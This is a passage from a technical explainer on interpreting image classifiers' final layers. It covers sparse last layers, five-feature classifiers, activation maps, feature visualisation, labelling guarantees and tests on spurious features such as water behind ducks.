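Darbinyan and co-authors tried deleting the features that respond to the background and fitting a last layer on the rest. They used Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly each of the 2,048 features depended on the bird's pixels and on the background's. They kept the 100 features that depended most on the bird and fitted a layer on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.2% to 67.7%, well short of the 82.9% reached with a balanced set. With features from DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, deletion made the results worse.

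The trouble is that a property need not have a feature of its own. Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $b$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the two features are

$$g_1 = y + b, \qquad g_2 = y - b$$

Neither $g_1$ nor $g_2$ represents the bird alone or the background alone. Deleting $g_2$ leaves only $g_1$, which is zero on every mismatched picture and so can't be used to classify those pictures. But $\frac{1}{2}g_1 + \frac{1}{2}g_2 = y$, and refitting the layer can find these weights, while no choice of deletions gives the same result.

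Darbinyan and co-authors therefore looked for a better mixture of the features before deleting any. They trained a linear autoencoder to sort the information into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one that holds the rest of what is needed to rebuild the original features. A layer fitted on the bird part alone reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group. Keeping only the 20 directions in which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%, about as high as with balanced pictures. Mixing features linearly and then weighting them is equivalent to applying a single linear layer, so weights that reach this accuracy also exist for the original features.

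A control experiment suggests that the ResNet-50's features only partly mix different properties. The researchers rotated the list of features at random, which preserves the information but spreads every property over many numbers. Selecting features by their dependence on the bird then no longer helped. Accuracy on the worst group was 55.8%, below the 60.2% without selection.

### Sparse final layers

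The lasso penalty in deep feature reweighting lets the new layer drop features it doesn't need. Wong and colleagues used a related penalty to make the layer short enough to read. They kept the features of a trained network and fitted new weights with the elastic net. For a single output, it chooses the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\beta_0$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

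The first term measures how badly the layer predicts the labels $y_i$ from the features $x_i$, which Wong and his co-authors first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For classification, a classification loss replaces the squared error. The second term penalises large weights. A higher $\lambda$ sets more of them to exactly zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values. The researchers fitted layers with different values of $\lambda$ and picked the sparsest one whose accuracy on validation pictures was within 5% of the best.

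On ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 features per class out of ResNet-50's 2,048. The researchers also measured how well each layer did with only its ten largest weights, and with everything except those ten:

| | Original layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Only the ten largest | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| All except the ten largest | 55.22% | 10.84% |

Sparsity lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points here, but by 6 on a set of ten kinds of scene. The lower rows show a problem with explaining an ordinary classifier by listing its top features. In the original layer, the ten features with the largest weights leave out a great deal, and the remaining features classify nearly as well on their own. In the sparse layer, the top ten cover most of what the classifier does.

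Annotators did far better with the sparse layer in the guessing game, and Wong and his co-authors ran two more experiments with people. In one, annotators saw pictures from two classes with high values of the same feature and judged whether the pictures shared a visual pattern. They found one in 20% more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer.

The other experiment examined the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet. For over 30% of them, setting one feature to zero corrected the answer. The researchers showed annotators these misclassified pictures, together with images illustrating the top feature of the wrongly predicted class and the top feature of the true class, without naming either class. Annotators said that the predicted class's feature was present in 70.7% of the pictures and that it was the better match in 60.1%. When a random feature was used instead, the figures were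 16.6% and 10.6%. This suggests that people could often see what had misled the classifier, at least for errors that could be corrected by setting one feature to zero.

### Does the sparse layer explain the original network?

Wong and his co-authors write that the features in the sparse layer "entirely determine the model's behavior". This is true of the network that ends in the sparse layer, but it can be completely false of the original network, which is often the one people want to understand when they fit such a layer.

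In the duck example, the original layer uses only the bill and brightness features, while the lasso keeps only the webbed feet. The two layers still agree on all six pictures. Fitting the sparse layer to the original classifier's logits instead of the labels wouldn't help, because on these pictures the logit difference equals the label. The two layers disagree only on new pictures, such as one of a duck whose feet are under water.

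Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two large classifiers agree. If one is right on 74.03% of pictures and the other on 72.24%, they could give different answers on as few as 1.8% of pictures or as many as 53.7%. Two layers fitted on the same features probably disagree at a rate towards the low end of that range. The rate is easy to measure, and anyone who uses one layer to explain the other should report it.

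Wong and his co-authors tested how well explanations from a sparse final layer apply to the original network, using language models that classify text. They used the sparse layer to identify words that activated a feature positively or negatively, then replaced a positive word in a sentence with a negative one. This changed the sentiment label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the original. They also added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that a sparse classifier had labelled correctly. The sparse classifier then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic, and the original network 62.2%. The 62.2% measures the original network's sensitivity to the word only if that network had labelled those comments toxic without it. Adding a chain-link fence or water to photographs made the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer" or "snorkel", but changed the original layer's prediction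 only in some cases. A sparse layer is therefore a good source of hypotheses about the original network, but each one needs to be tested on the original.

Even with the elastic net, the choice among similar features can be partly arbitrary. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the label. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, the formula gives the first a weight of 0.40 and the second a weight of zero. If their correlations with the label were swapped, their weights would be swapped too. In a training set of a few hundred pictures, chance alone could cause this. Refitting on several random samples of the training pictures would show which features are selected consistently.

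### Five features per class

Even 20 or 30 weighted features are a lot to keep in mind. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) built classifiers in which each class has exactly five features, drawn from a pool of 50 that all classes share. Each of the five has a weight of 1 and there is no bias, so the class's logit is the sum of its five features.

They start with an ordinary network, trained with an extra loss that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the picture. A computer program then solves an optimisation problem to decide which features to keep and which classes get them:

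$$\max_{W,\,s}\;\; \sum_{c,k} a_{c,k}\,w_{c,k}\,s_k \;-\; s^\top R\,s \;+\; v^\top s$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the program keeps feature $k$, and $w_{c,k}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The number $a_{c,k}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class label over the training pictures. $R$ penalises keeping features that resemble each other, and $v$ favours features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. The researchers then fix these assignments and continue to train the earlier layers, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

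This formula doesn't use the original network's weights. QPM assigns features by how well they separate the classes. In the duck example, the correlations with "duck" are 0.52 for the bill feature, 0 for brightness and 1 for the webbed feet. The program would therefore favour the webbed feet, which the original layer doesn't use, and pass over brightness, even though the original layer would lose a third of its correct answers without it.

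Training the earlier layers again is what keeps the accuracy high. This table compares QPM with the network it started from and with Wong and colleagues' fitting method, limited to an average of five features per class on frozen features:

| | Original ResNet-50 | Sparse layer on frozen features | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 86.6% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 92.1% | 86.8% | 91.8% |
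| ImageNet | 76.1% | 58.0% | 74.2% |

On ImageNet, QPM regains most of the 18 points that the frozen features lose, but its features are no longer those of the original network. Refitting was informative because it compared different weights on identical features. QPM doesn't allow that comparison, so it can't be used to show what the original classifier relied on.

*DINO-QPM* also produces new features. It leaves the DINOv2 network frozen but places a small trainable network between DINOv2's output and the sparse layer, so the 50 features that a reader sees are not DINOv2's own. It is more accurate than an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole picture, at 88.3% against 87.9% on CUB and 94.0% against 91.7% on Stanford Cars.

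### Using the sparse classifier itself

One reply to these objections is to use the sparse network instead of explaining the original one. If the classifier with five features per class makes the decisions, its last layer describes them exactly, and it no longer matters which of several similar features the fitting procedure happened to choose. This is a sensible plan for a new system, since the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to about 2 points. It doesn't help someone who has to account for decisions an existing network has already made.

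An exact last layer can help a reader anticipate a classifier's mistakes. QPM's representations of the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in a feature that responds to the head. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of a Doberman with its head out of view, which QPM classifies as a Rottweiler. A reader who knew the five features of each breed could have predicted that QPM would have difficulty with such a photograph.

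A short list of features can still include a bad one. In the two-feature network at the start of this section, the background feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label in the 95% training set, and the bird feature has 0.71. A layer limited to one feature will keep the background. It will be right on 95% of pictures like its training pictures and wrong on every mismatched bird. Sparsity makes this problem easy to catch if the remaining feature has one recognisable meaning and someone identifies it as a water detector.

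Many of QPM's features don't represent a single concept. QPM assigns five of its 50 features to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so each feature serves 100 classes on average, and it would be hard to name one property that 100 classes share. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined what the features of trained QPMs respond to. For each feature, they took correctly classified training pictures from the classes that use it and recorded which filters in the earlier layers were active on each picture. If the pictures fell into separate clusters, they treated each cluster as a distinct concept.

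They first tried this on a QPM trained on both bird species and car models, where the answer was known. Some of its features served both birds and cars, and the clusters separated the two perfectly, although the method had no information about which classes were birds. They found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB alone and 4.9 on ImageNet. The exact counts vary with the method, and when they clustered the pictures by another vision model's output instead, they got between 2.7 and 6.9 concepts per feature on CUB, depending on how they used that output. The features shared by birds and cars are solid evidence that a feature in a five-feature layer can respond to several unrelated things.

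MonoQPM then replaces each feature with its separate concepts, so an explanation can use the bird concept or the car concept instead of a feature that covers both. To decide which concept is present in a picture, it finds the class with the highest logit among those that use the feature, and picks a concept that belongs to that class. This guarantees that the classifier's top answer stays the same, but it also makes the explanation depend on that answer. If the network mistakes a red car for a cardinal, MonoQPM will report a bird concept.

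## What a feature stands for

Even a layer with five features per class explains little until someone names the features. Premise 3 of the usual argument names feature 1 as standing for the broad bill. People find a name by collecting the photographs on which the feature is highest, mapping where in a photograph its filter responds, or altering an image until the feature's value rises.

### Photographs with the highest values

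Singla and Feizi took the five training pictures that scored highest on a feature, among those their network assigned to a class, and asked workers what the feature responded to in them. They then checked whether the pattern continued beyond those five for the 160 features that workers had judged to respond to something other than the class's object. For each feature, they took the 65 training pictures of the class with the highest values, about 5% of the class, and workers compared the five highest of the 65 with the five lowest. For 152 of the features, most workers said that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both sets. This is good evidence about the top 5% of one class, but not about the rest of that class or any other class.

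Properties that occur together are a harder problem. Suppose that the ducks in a collection are nearly always on water, and take three features that respond to bills and water in different ways:

| Picture | Feature X | Feature Y | Feature Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Duck on land | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Water without a duck | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pigeon on a pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X responds mostly to the bill, Y mostly to the water, and Z only to the two together. All three are highest on ducks on water and lowest on pigeons, so looking at their highest and lowest pictures doesn't distinguish them. Looking at a hundred top pictures instead of five wouldn't help, because those would also show ducks on water. The pictures in the two middle rows do distinguish the features, but pictures like these are rare in this collection and never rank among the highest.

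### The class activation map

When the top pictures share several properties, a heatmap can help show which one the feature responds to if those properties are in different parts of the picture. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap marks the ground and not the water or the sky. To make a heatmap, they take the feature's map before averaging, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and enlarge it to the size of the picture. The rescaling hides the strength of the response. A map that peaks at 0.02 reaches the same brightness as one that peaks at 20, so a heatmap should come with the feature's value.

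One can also combine the maps of all the features into a single map for a class. Let $a_k(u,v)$ be the value of filter $k$'s map at position $(u,v)$, on a grid of $H \times W$ positions. The feature is the average of the map:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} a_k(u,v)$$

Putting this into the formula for the logit, and moving the bias to the left, gives

$$z_c - b_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} a_k(u,v) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v), \qquad M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(u,v)$$

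Averaging and weighting are both linear, so they can be done in either order, and the logit is the average of $M_c$ over all positions plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues introduced $M_c$ in 2015 as the class activation map, with sums in place of averages and the bias set to zero. *Semantic Concentration for Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses the average, as here. The derivation fails for a network like VGG, where dense layers with ReLUs come between the maps and the final layer.

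Here is the three-feature network again, with made-up maps of four positions that average to the feature values 2, 1 and 0.5:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Map for A | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Map for B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
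| A minus B | 5.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.7 |

The averages are the logits and the logit difference from before. A's map is positive everywhere, but only position 1 favours A over B. Adding 1 to both of feature 2's weights would raise A's map at positions 3 and 4 from 0.4 to 2.4 without changing the last row. To explain a choice between two classes, one should therefore look at the difference between their maps. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building for which the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat part below.

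These maps are often good at finding objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum, and used some rules to choose among boxes. Their network, trained only on class labels, had a localisation error of 37.1% on ImageNet when allowed five guesses per picture, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes drawn by people.

### What each position draws on

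The map shows exactly where on the final grid the evidence for a class was, but the value at each position can usually be affected by much more of the picture than the patch beneath it. The part of the picture that can affect a position's value is called its receptive field. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of a network whose 16 final positions each have a receptive field of 200 × 200 pixels in a picture of 224 × 224. Each field covers about 80% of the picture, and adjacent fields are shifted by only 8 pixels. Most networks also add padding around their maps, which makes even this correspondence between positions and parts of the picture inexact.

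A network may use only part of a large receptive field. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) searched for picture patches with similar features in an early convolutional network, and found that the patches resembled each other mainly at the centres of their receptive fields. More recent evidence shows that deeper networks don't always follow this pattern. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) picked one position on the final grid, changed the picture step by step until the filters' values there approached zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some positions of a 101-layer ResNet depended on a small area such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. The paper illustrates this with a few pictures, and the pixels that can suppress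 a response need not be the ones that normally produce it. Still, the result rules out the assumption that a position depends only on the pixels beneath it.

A more direct test changes only the pixels outside the highlighted region. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) applied this test to classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. The test draws a box around the most active tenth of the map, then searches for changes outside the box that lower the activation inside it. If it finds any, the activation depended partly on pixels outside the box.

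Sometimes a map shows which part of a picture a classifier depends on, but not what it detects there. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's activations, and mapped which parts of the picture each one relied on. The classifier for "building" often relied on the upper corners. Sky detection doesn't seem to explain this, because a sky detector should mark the whole sky and not just a corner. The reliance on corners was weaker when the activations were pooled over positions.

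### The cougar and the wires

Even a perfectly sharp heatmap can't separate two things in the same place. One of Singla and Feizi's features is high on photographs of cougars behind wires, and its heatmap covers both the animal and the wires. The photographs and heatmaps therefore support the labels "cougar" and "wires" equally well.

They distinguished the two with what they call a feature attack. Starting from a top picture, the attack calculates how to change each pixel to increase the feature, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this 25 times while limiting the total change. This amplified the wires but not the cougar, which suggests that the feature stands for the wires.

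The method worked partly because the features come from a ResNet-50 that was trained adversarially, on pictures altered to mislead it. In ordinary networks, raising a feature this way often produces noise or changes that people can't see. The label "wires" therefore describes a feature of the adversarially trained network, and an ordinary ResNet-50 may have no such feature.

Most of the labels in their study relied on the heatmaps, and few depended on the amplified images. Workers had to give reasons for their answers, and they mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times but the amplified images only 29 times. They had been instructed to ignore the amplified images unless the red region covered several objects, so the low count isn't evidence against the method.

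### Images optimised from scratch

Other researchers start from random noise and adjust the whole image until it activates a unit as much as possible. Without further constraints, the result is unreadable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image that an AlexNet variant classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like fine-grained static to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images, so what people see depends partly on those constraints.

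Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that optimised images can be completely misleading about what a unit responds to. They added a small circuit to an image classifier to detect whether the input was a photograph or an image being optimised. On photographs, a unit responded to feathers as before, but optimising an image to activate it could produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The classifier's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

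They also tested an ordinary network, which would not be expected to contain such a circuit. They optimised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. An image optimised for the cat class was no more similar to cat photographs than pictures of pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third, which includes the final layer, so the result is weaker evidence against using optimised images to interpret final-layer features than to interpret features in the middle layers. It still suggests that an image optimised for a final-layer feature can produce a high value through different activations in earlier layers than a photograph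 does.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better optimisation can't remove one limit of this approach. Even if we know a feature's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them, no method of predicting its value on other images can guarantee, for a general neural network, a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the two. For example, features X, Y and Z have the same extremes, but their values on a duck on land are 2, 1 and 0. The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that guesses from optimised images are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it.

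#### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

Supporters of optimised images argued that photographs can't show whether a unit responds to dog eyes or dog faces, for example, because the two nearly always appear together. They expected optimisation to add only what activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument with 323 online participants. The units were averaged filter maps from nine layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier.

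In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. Each copy had a square patch covering a different place. One patch was where covering the picture lowered the activation most, and the other was where it did least damage. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, after looking at nine reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
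|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs with the highest values | 67% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except at the most important patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The optimised images helped, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 73% with photographs and 69% with optimised images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63% without any reference images, so people may have got most of their correct answers without knowing anything about the unit.

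People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but performed close to chance on many others. They also did better when the two patches had very different effects. A square of fixed size is a crude way to cover an eye without covering the rest of the face, so the test may understate what people learned. Even so, the results don't support the claim that optimised images isolate the cause of a response better than photographs do.

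### Labels based only on the strongest responses

A feature can respond to several unrelated things, as the features used for both birds and cars did in the five-feature classifiers. Whether somebody notices depends on which pictures they look at. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) automates the judgement with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. The model is shown the 20 pictures that activate a unit most, with heatmaps, and judges whether a single visual concept explains them all. The study also checked the approach with a prediction task on held-out data and varied the number of pictures.

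A feature's second meaning can easily be absent from its top 20 pictures. Suppose a feature is around 10 on red cars and around 6 on cardinals, and 100 of the 50,000 pictures show red cars. All of the top 20 will show red cars, and the judge will correctly report that they have one thing in common. But if the last layer gives the feature a large weight for "cardinal", the values around 6 are the ones that matter for that class.

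O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, looked at mid-range values instead. They trained a network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six pictures with the highest logit for "square" all showed large squares, with no sign that position mattered. They then randomly sampled six pictures with "square" logits near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. These pictures revealed the influence of position because five of the six had a shape outside its usual position.

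Six pictures are a small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues found the same pattern at other strengths of the correlation, and the approach also worked on photographs. When they grouped mid-range pictures from the celebrity dataset, one group contained blond people with short hair or a masculine jaw, whom the network had trouble classifying as blond. Refitting the last layer on data chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5%. They studied the output units for classes and left the features in earlier layers to future work, but the reasoning also applies to final-layer features, since the duck on land and the empty pond have middle values there too.

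Neuroscientists have a similar problem interpreting neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a computer model of neurons in monkeys' visual systems to predict how the neurons would respond to 1.2 million photographs. It argues that, for neurons with graded responses, the most activating images show only half of what a neuron encodes, because other images push its activity below the resting level. A final-layer feature that follows a ReLU can't fall below zero, so the comparison is only partial.

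### Guarantees for labels

Labelling features by computer makes it possible to ask how far a label can be trusted. The computer runs a set of pictures through the network, compares the feature's values with the presence of each property on a list, and chooses the property that matches best. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this is machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a label that matches a given part of the network instead of a network that matches given labels. The mathematics used to bound overfitting in training therefore also applies to labelling.

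Treat the feature as either on or off, for example on for the 5% of pictures with the highest values, and count how often a label agrees with it. With $n$ randomly sampled pictures and a list of $|C|$ labels, the measured agreement of every label is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true agreement. With 10,000 pictures, 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list.

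High agreement between a label and a feature can mean very little when the property the label describes is rare. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the feature is on for 5% of pictures and the property is present in 0.1%. The label agrees with the feature on 95.08% of pictures but accounts for only 1.8% of the pictures where the feature is on. A label that never applied would agree on 95%. A stricter measure is the probability that the feature is higher on a random picture with the property than on one without it. But in the same situation, its formula allows an error of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reducing this to 0.023 would take about ten million pictures.

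Other labels can fit a feature almost as well as the best one, so Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on 100 random resamples of the pictures and report the set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the runs. They derive a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label, but the proof assumes that the runs are independent, even though they all reuse the same pictures. On ResNet-50, one popular labelling method gave fairly stable, concrete labels, while another gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

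That limit assumes that the right label is on the list and matches the feature better than every other label by a fixed margin. If bills and water always appear together in the pictures, both labels match equally well, so there is no margin. The guarantees are about similarity on pictures like those sampled, so they can rule out a label that fits by luck, but not one that fits because of a correlation in the pictures. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with such a case, a feature of a chest X-ray classifier that seems to represent cloudy lungs but responds to a hospital's markings.

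### What would refute a label

A label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature, so it should be clear in advance what would count against it. For the label "Feature 1 responds to broad bills", that would be low values on many pictures with clearly visible broad bills, or high values on many pictures without them. The test pictures should cover every class and the whole range of the feature's values, and exclude the pictures that suggested the label. Whoever judges whether a broad bill is visible shouldn't know the feature's value.

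If the bill always appears with water, only new or edited pictures can show which one the feature responds to. The label is wrong if changing the bill doesn't change the feature, and incomplete if changing the water also changes it. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) offers a way to find candidates for such edits. It fits a linear map from ResNet-50's final-layer features to the inputs of an image generator, so that raising or lowering one feature produces a realistic picture of the result. Software then measures how parts such as the eyes or ears have changed in size, brightness, texture, shape and angle. Because the generator learned from photographs, it may change several things together if they usually appear together, so each new picture must be run through the classifier to confirm that the intended feature changed.

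For the cougar, a first test would need only photographs of wires with no animal behind them and photographs of cougars in the open. If the feature is high on the wires and low on the cougars, "wires" remains a plausible interpretation. If it is high on both, the feature responds to either one. If it is low on both, it responds only to wires and a cougar together.

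## Changing the image to test what the classifier relies on

A photograph of wires with no cougar behind them can show whether a feature responds to wires. It can't show whether the classifier needs the wires in order to answer "cougar", because that depends on all the other features too. To test whether a classifier relies on a property, one changes the property in the picture, holds the rest of the picture fixed and compares the outputs. Let $x$ be the original picture and $x'$ the edited copy. The effect on the choice between A and B is

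$$[z_A(x)-z_B(x)]-[z_A(x')-z_B(x')]$$

Nobody has to know the weights or name a feature to calculate this. The hard part is holding the rest of the picture fixed.

### Is the property needed, or is it enough?

Some researchers remove the property and keep the object, to test whether the classifier needs the property. Others show the property without the object, to test whether the property alone is enough to produce the answer.

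In each of two hypothetical duck classifiers, a visible bill adds 2 to the lead of "duck" over its closest rival, and water adds another 2. With neither in the picture, the lead is −1 in the first classifier and −3 in the second.

| In the picture | Lead in the first classifier | Lead in the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bill and water | 3 | 1 |
| Bill only | 1 | −1 |
| Water only | 1 | −1 |
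| Neither | −1 | −3 |

Removing the water lowers the lead by 2 in both classifiers, but it changes only the second one's answer. The water alone is enough to produce the answer in the first classifier but not in the second. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude from the removal test that the first classifier doesn't rely on water, and from the water-only test that the second doesn't. A test should therefore report the change in the scores as well as the change in the answers.

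### Noise in marked regions

Singla and Feizi used a version of the removal test on ImageNet. They chose 232 of the 1,000 classes, including those on which several networks were most and least accurate, and took the five features with the highest importance scores for each, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. For each pair, five crowd workers judged whether the feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious for a class if most of the workers chose a separate object or the background.

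By this rule, 160 of the pairs were spurious and 1,000 were core. The spurious ones came from 93 classes, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher in the ranking, so a longer list would probably have included more of them.

For each pair, the researchers then took the class's top 65 training pictures for the feature, used the feature's heatmap as a mask $m$, and added random noise $z$ to the picture:

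$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by the mask's value there. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2. Where the mask is 0, the picture is unchanged. The collection of pictures and masks, called Salient ImageNet, contains 52,521 pictures.

The clearest result is for "drake", the class for male ducks. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. With 65 pictures per feature, the difference is at least 27 pictures against at most 3, far too large to be chance. Water usually covers more of a picture than a head does, so the spurious regions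 may have received more noise in total. Singla and Feizi checked for this by making the average amount of noise similar in both kinds of region, and found similar trends.

Other classes give weaker evidence. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region did. A class can meet this condition because noise is unusually harmful in one spurious region and unusually harmless in one core region, even if its other regions don't differ this way. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core ones. The researchers conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two, but the averages would look the same if the networks were sensitive to noise anywhere in the picture. Adding noise to regions of the same size that no important feature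 responds to would help tell these explanations apart.

Classes with the same accuracy on clean pictures can also differ in how much accuracy they lose when noise is added to the spurious regions. The tested network classified every unaltered picture of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. With much stronger noise in the spurious regions ($\sigma = 2$), it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

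The masks came from Singla and Feizi's adversarially trained ResNet-50, not from the ordinary networks being tested. They can still be used to test those networks, because once a mask marks the water in an image, one can add noise there and run any classifier on the result. But the drake result doesn't show that the ordinary ResNet-50 has a feature for water. The masks will also miss any property that only the ordinary network uses. They will miss properties without a location in the image too, such as a person's sex, and the researchers say their method may not work for these.

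### The property without the object

In the Salient ImageNet pictures, the object is always present. Neuhaus and colleagues asked whether a spurious feature could produce the prediction by itself, and they call such a feature "harmful". Their main example is a bird feeder that makes a classifier predict "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in the picture.

They looked for such properties in the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of features multiplied by their weights for class $k$, and $\bar\psi_k$ its average over the class's training pictures. They applied principal component analysis to the differences $\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k$, which gave perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, in order of how much the pictures vary along them. Each direction is a component, and its contribution to the logit is

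$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far the picture lies along the direction. The first factor is the sum of the direction's entries, because the logit is a sum of the weighted features. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the logit.

Suppose there are only two features, and on one image their weighted values are 2.0 and 0.5 above the class average. Let the components be $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$.

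| | Distance along the direction | Sum of entries | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.24 |
| Component 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| **Total** | | | **2.50** |

The total equals 2.0 + 0.5, as it should. The picture lies almost as far along the second direction as along the first, but the second direction hardly affects the logit because its two entries nearly cancel.

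Using components has an advantage over ranking single features because perpendicular directions tend to pick out different groups of pictures, whereas the five features with the highest importance scores for a class often respond to similar ones. For "hummingbird", the top five features in Singla and Feizi's network didn't reveal the feeder. But the component method depends on variation within the class. If every training picture of a duck showed water in the same way, no component would correspond to water.

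For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. They started from a plain grey image and optimised it to raise each component, then kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with most confidence. A person marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The optimised image mainly showed something other than the class's object.
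- The five training pictures with the highest values consistently showed that thing.
- The heatmaps mostly fell outside the object.

Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

The researchers chose 100 of these components and collected 75 photographs for each that showed the property without the object. They found most of the photographs by sorting the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the component's value. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that the property was there and the object was not, and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers predicted the class. They called the test set Spurious ImageNet.

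#### What the photographs show

All four classifiers labelled some photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, and none of them is "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible label available. Photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence that the classifiers rely on the feeder, because they labelled these "hummingbird" too, even though "bee" is one of the classes. They also labelled many fountains as fireboats, apparently because jets of water appear more often in the training pictures of fireboats than in those of fountains.

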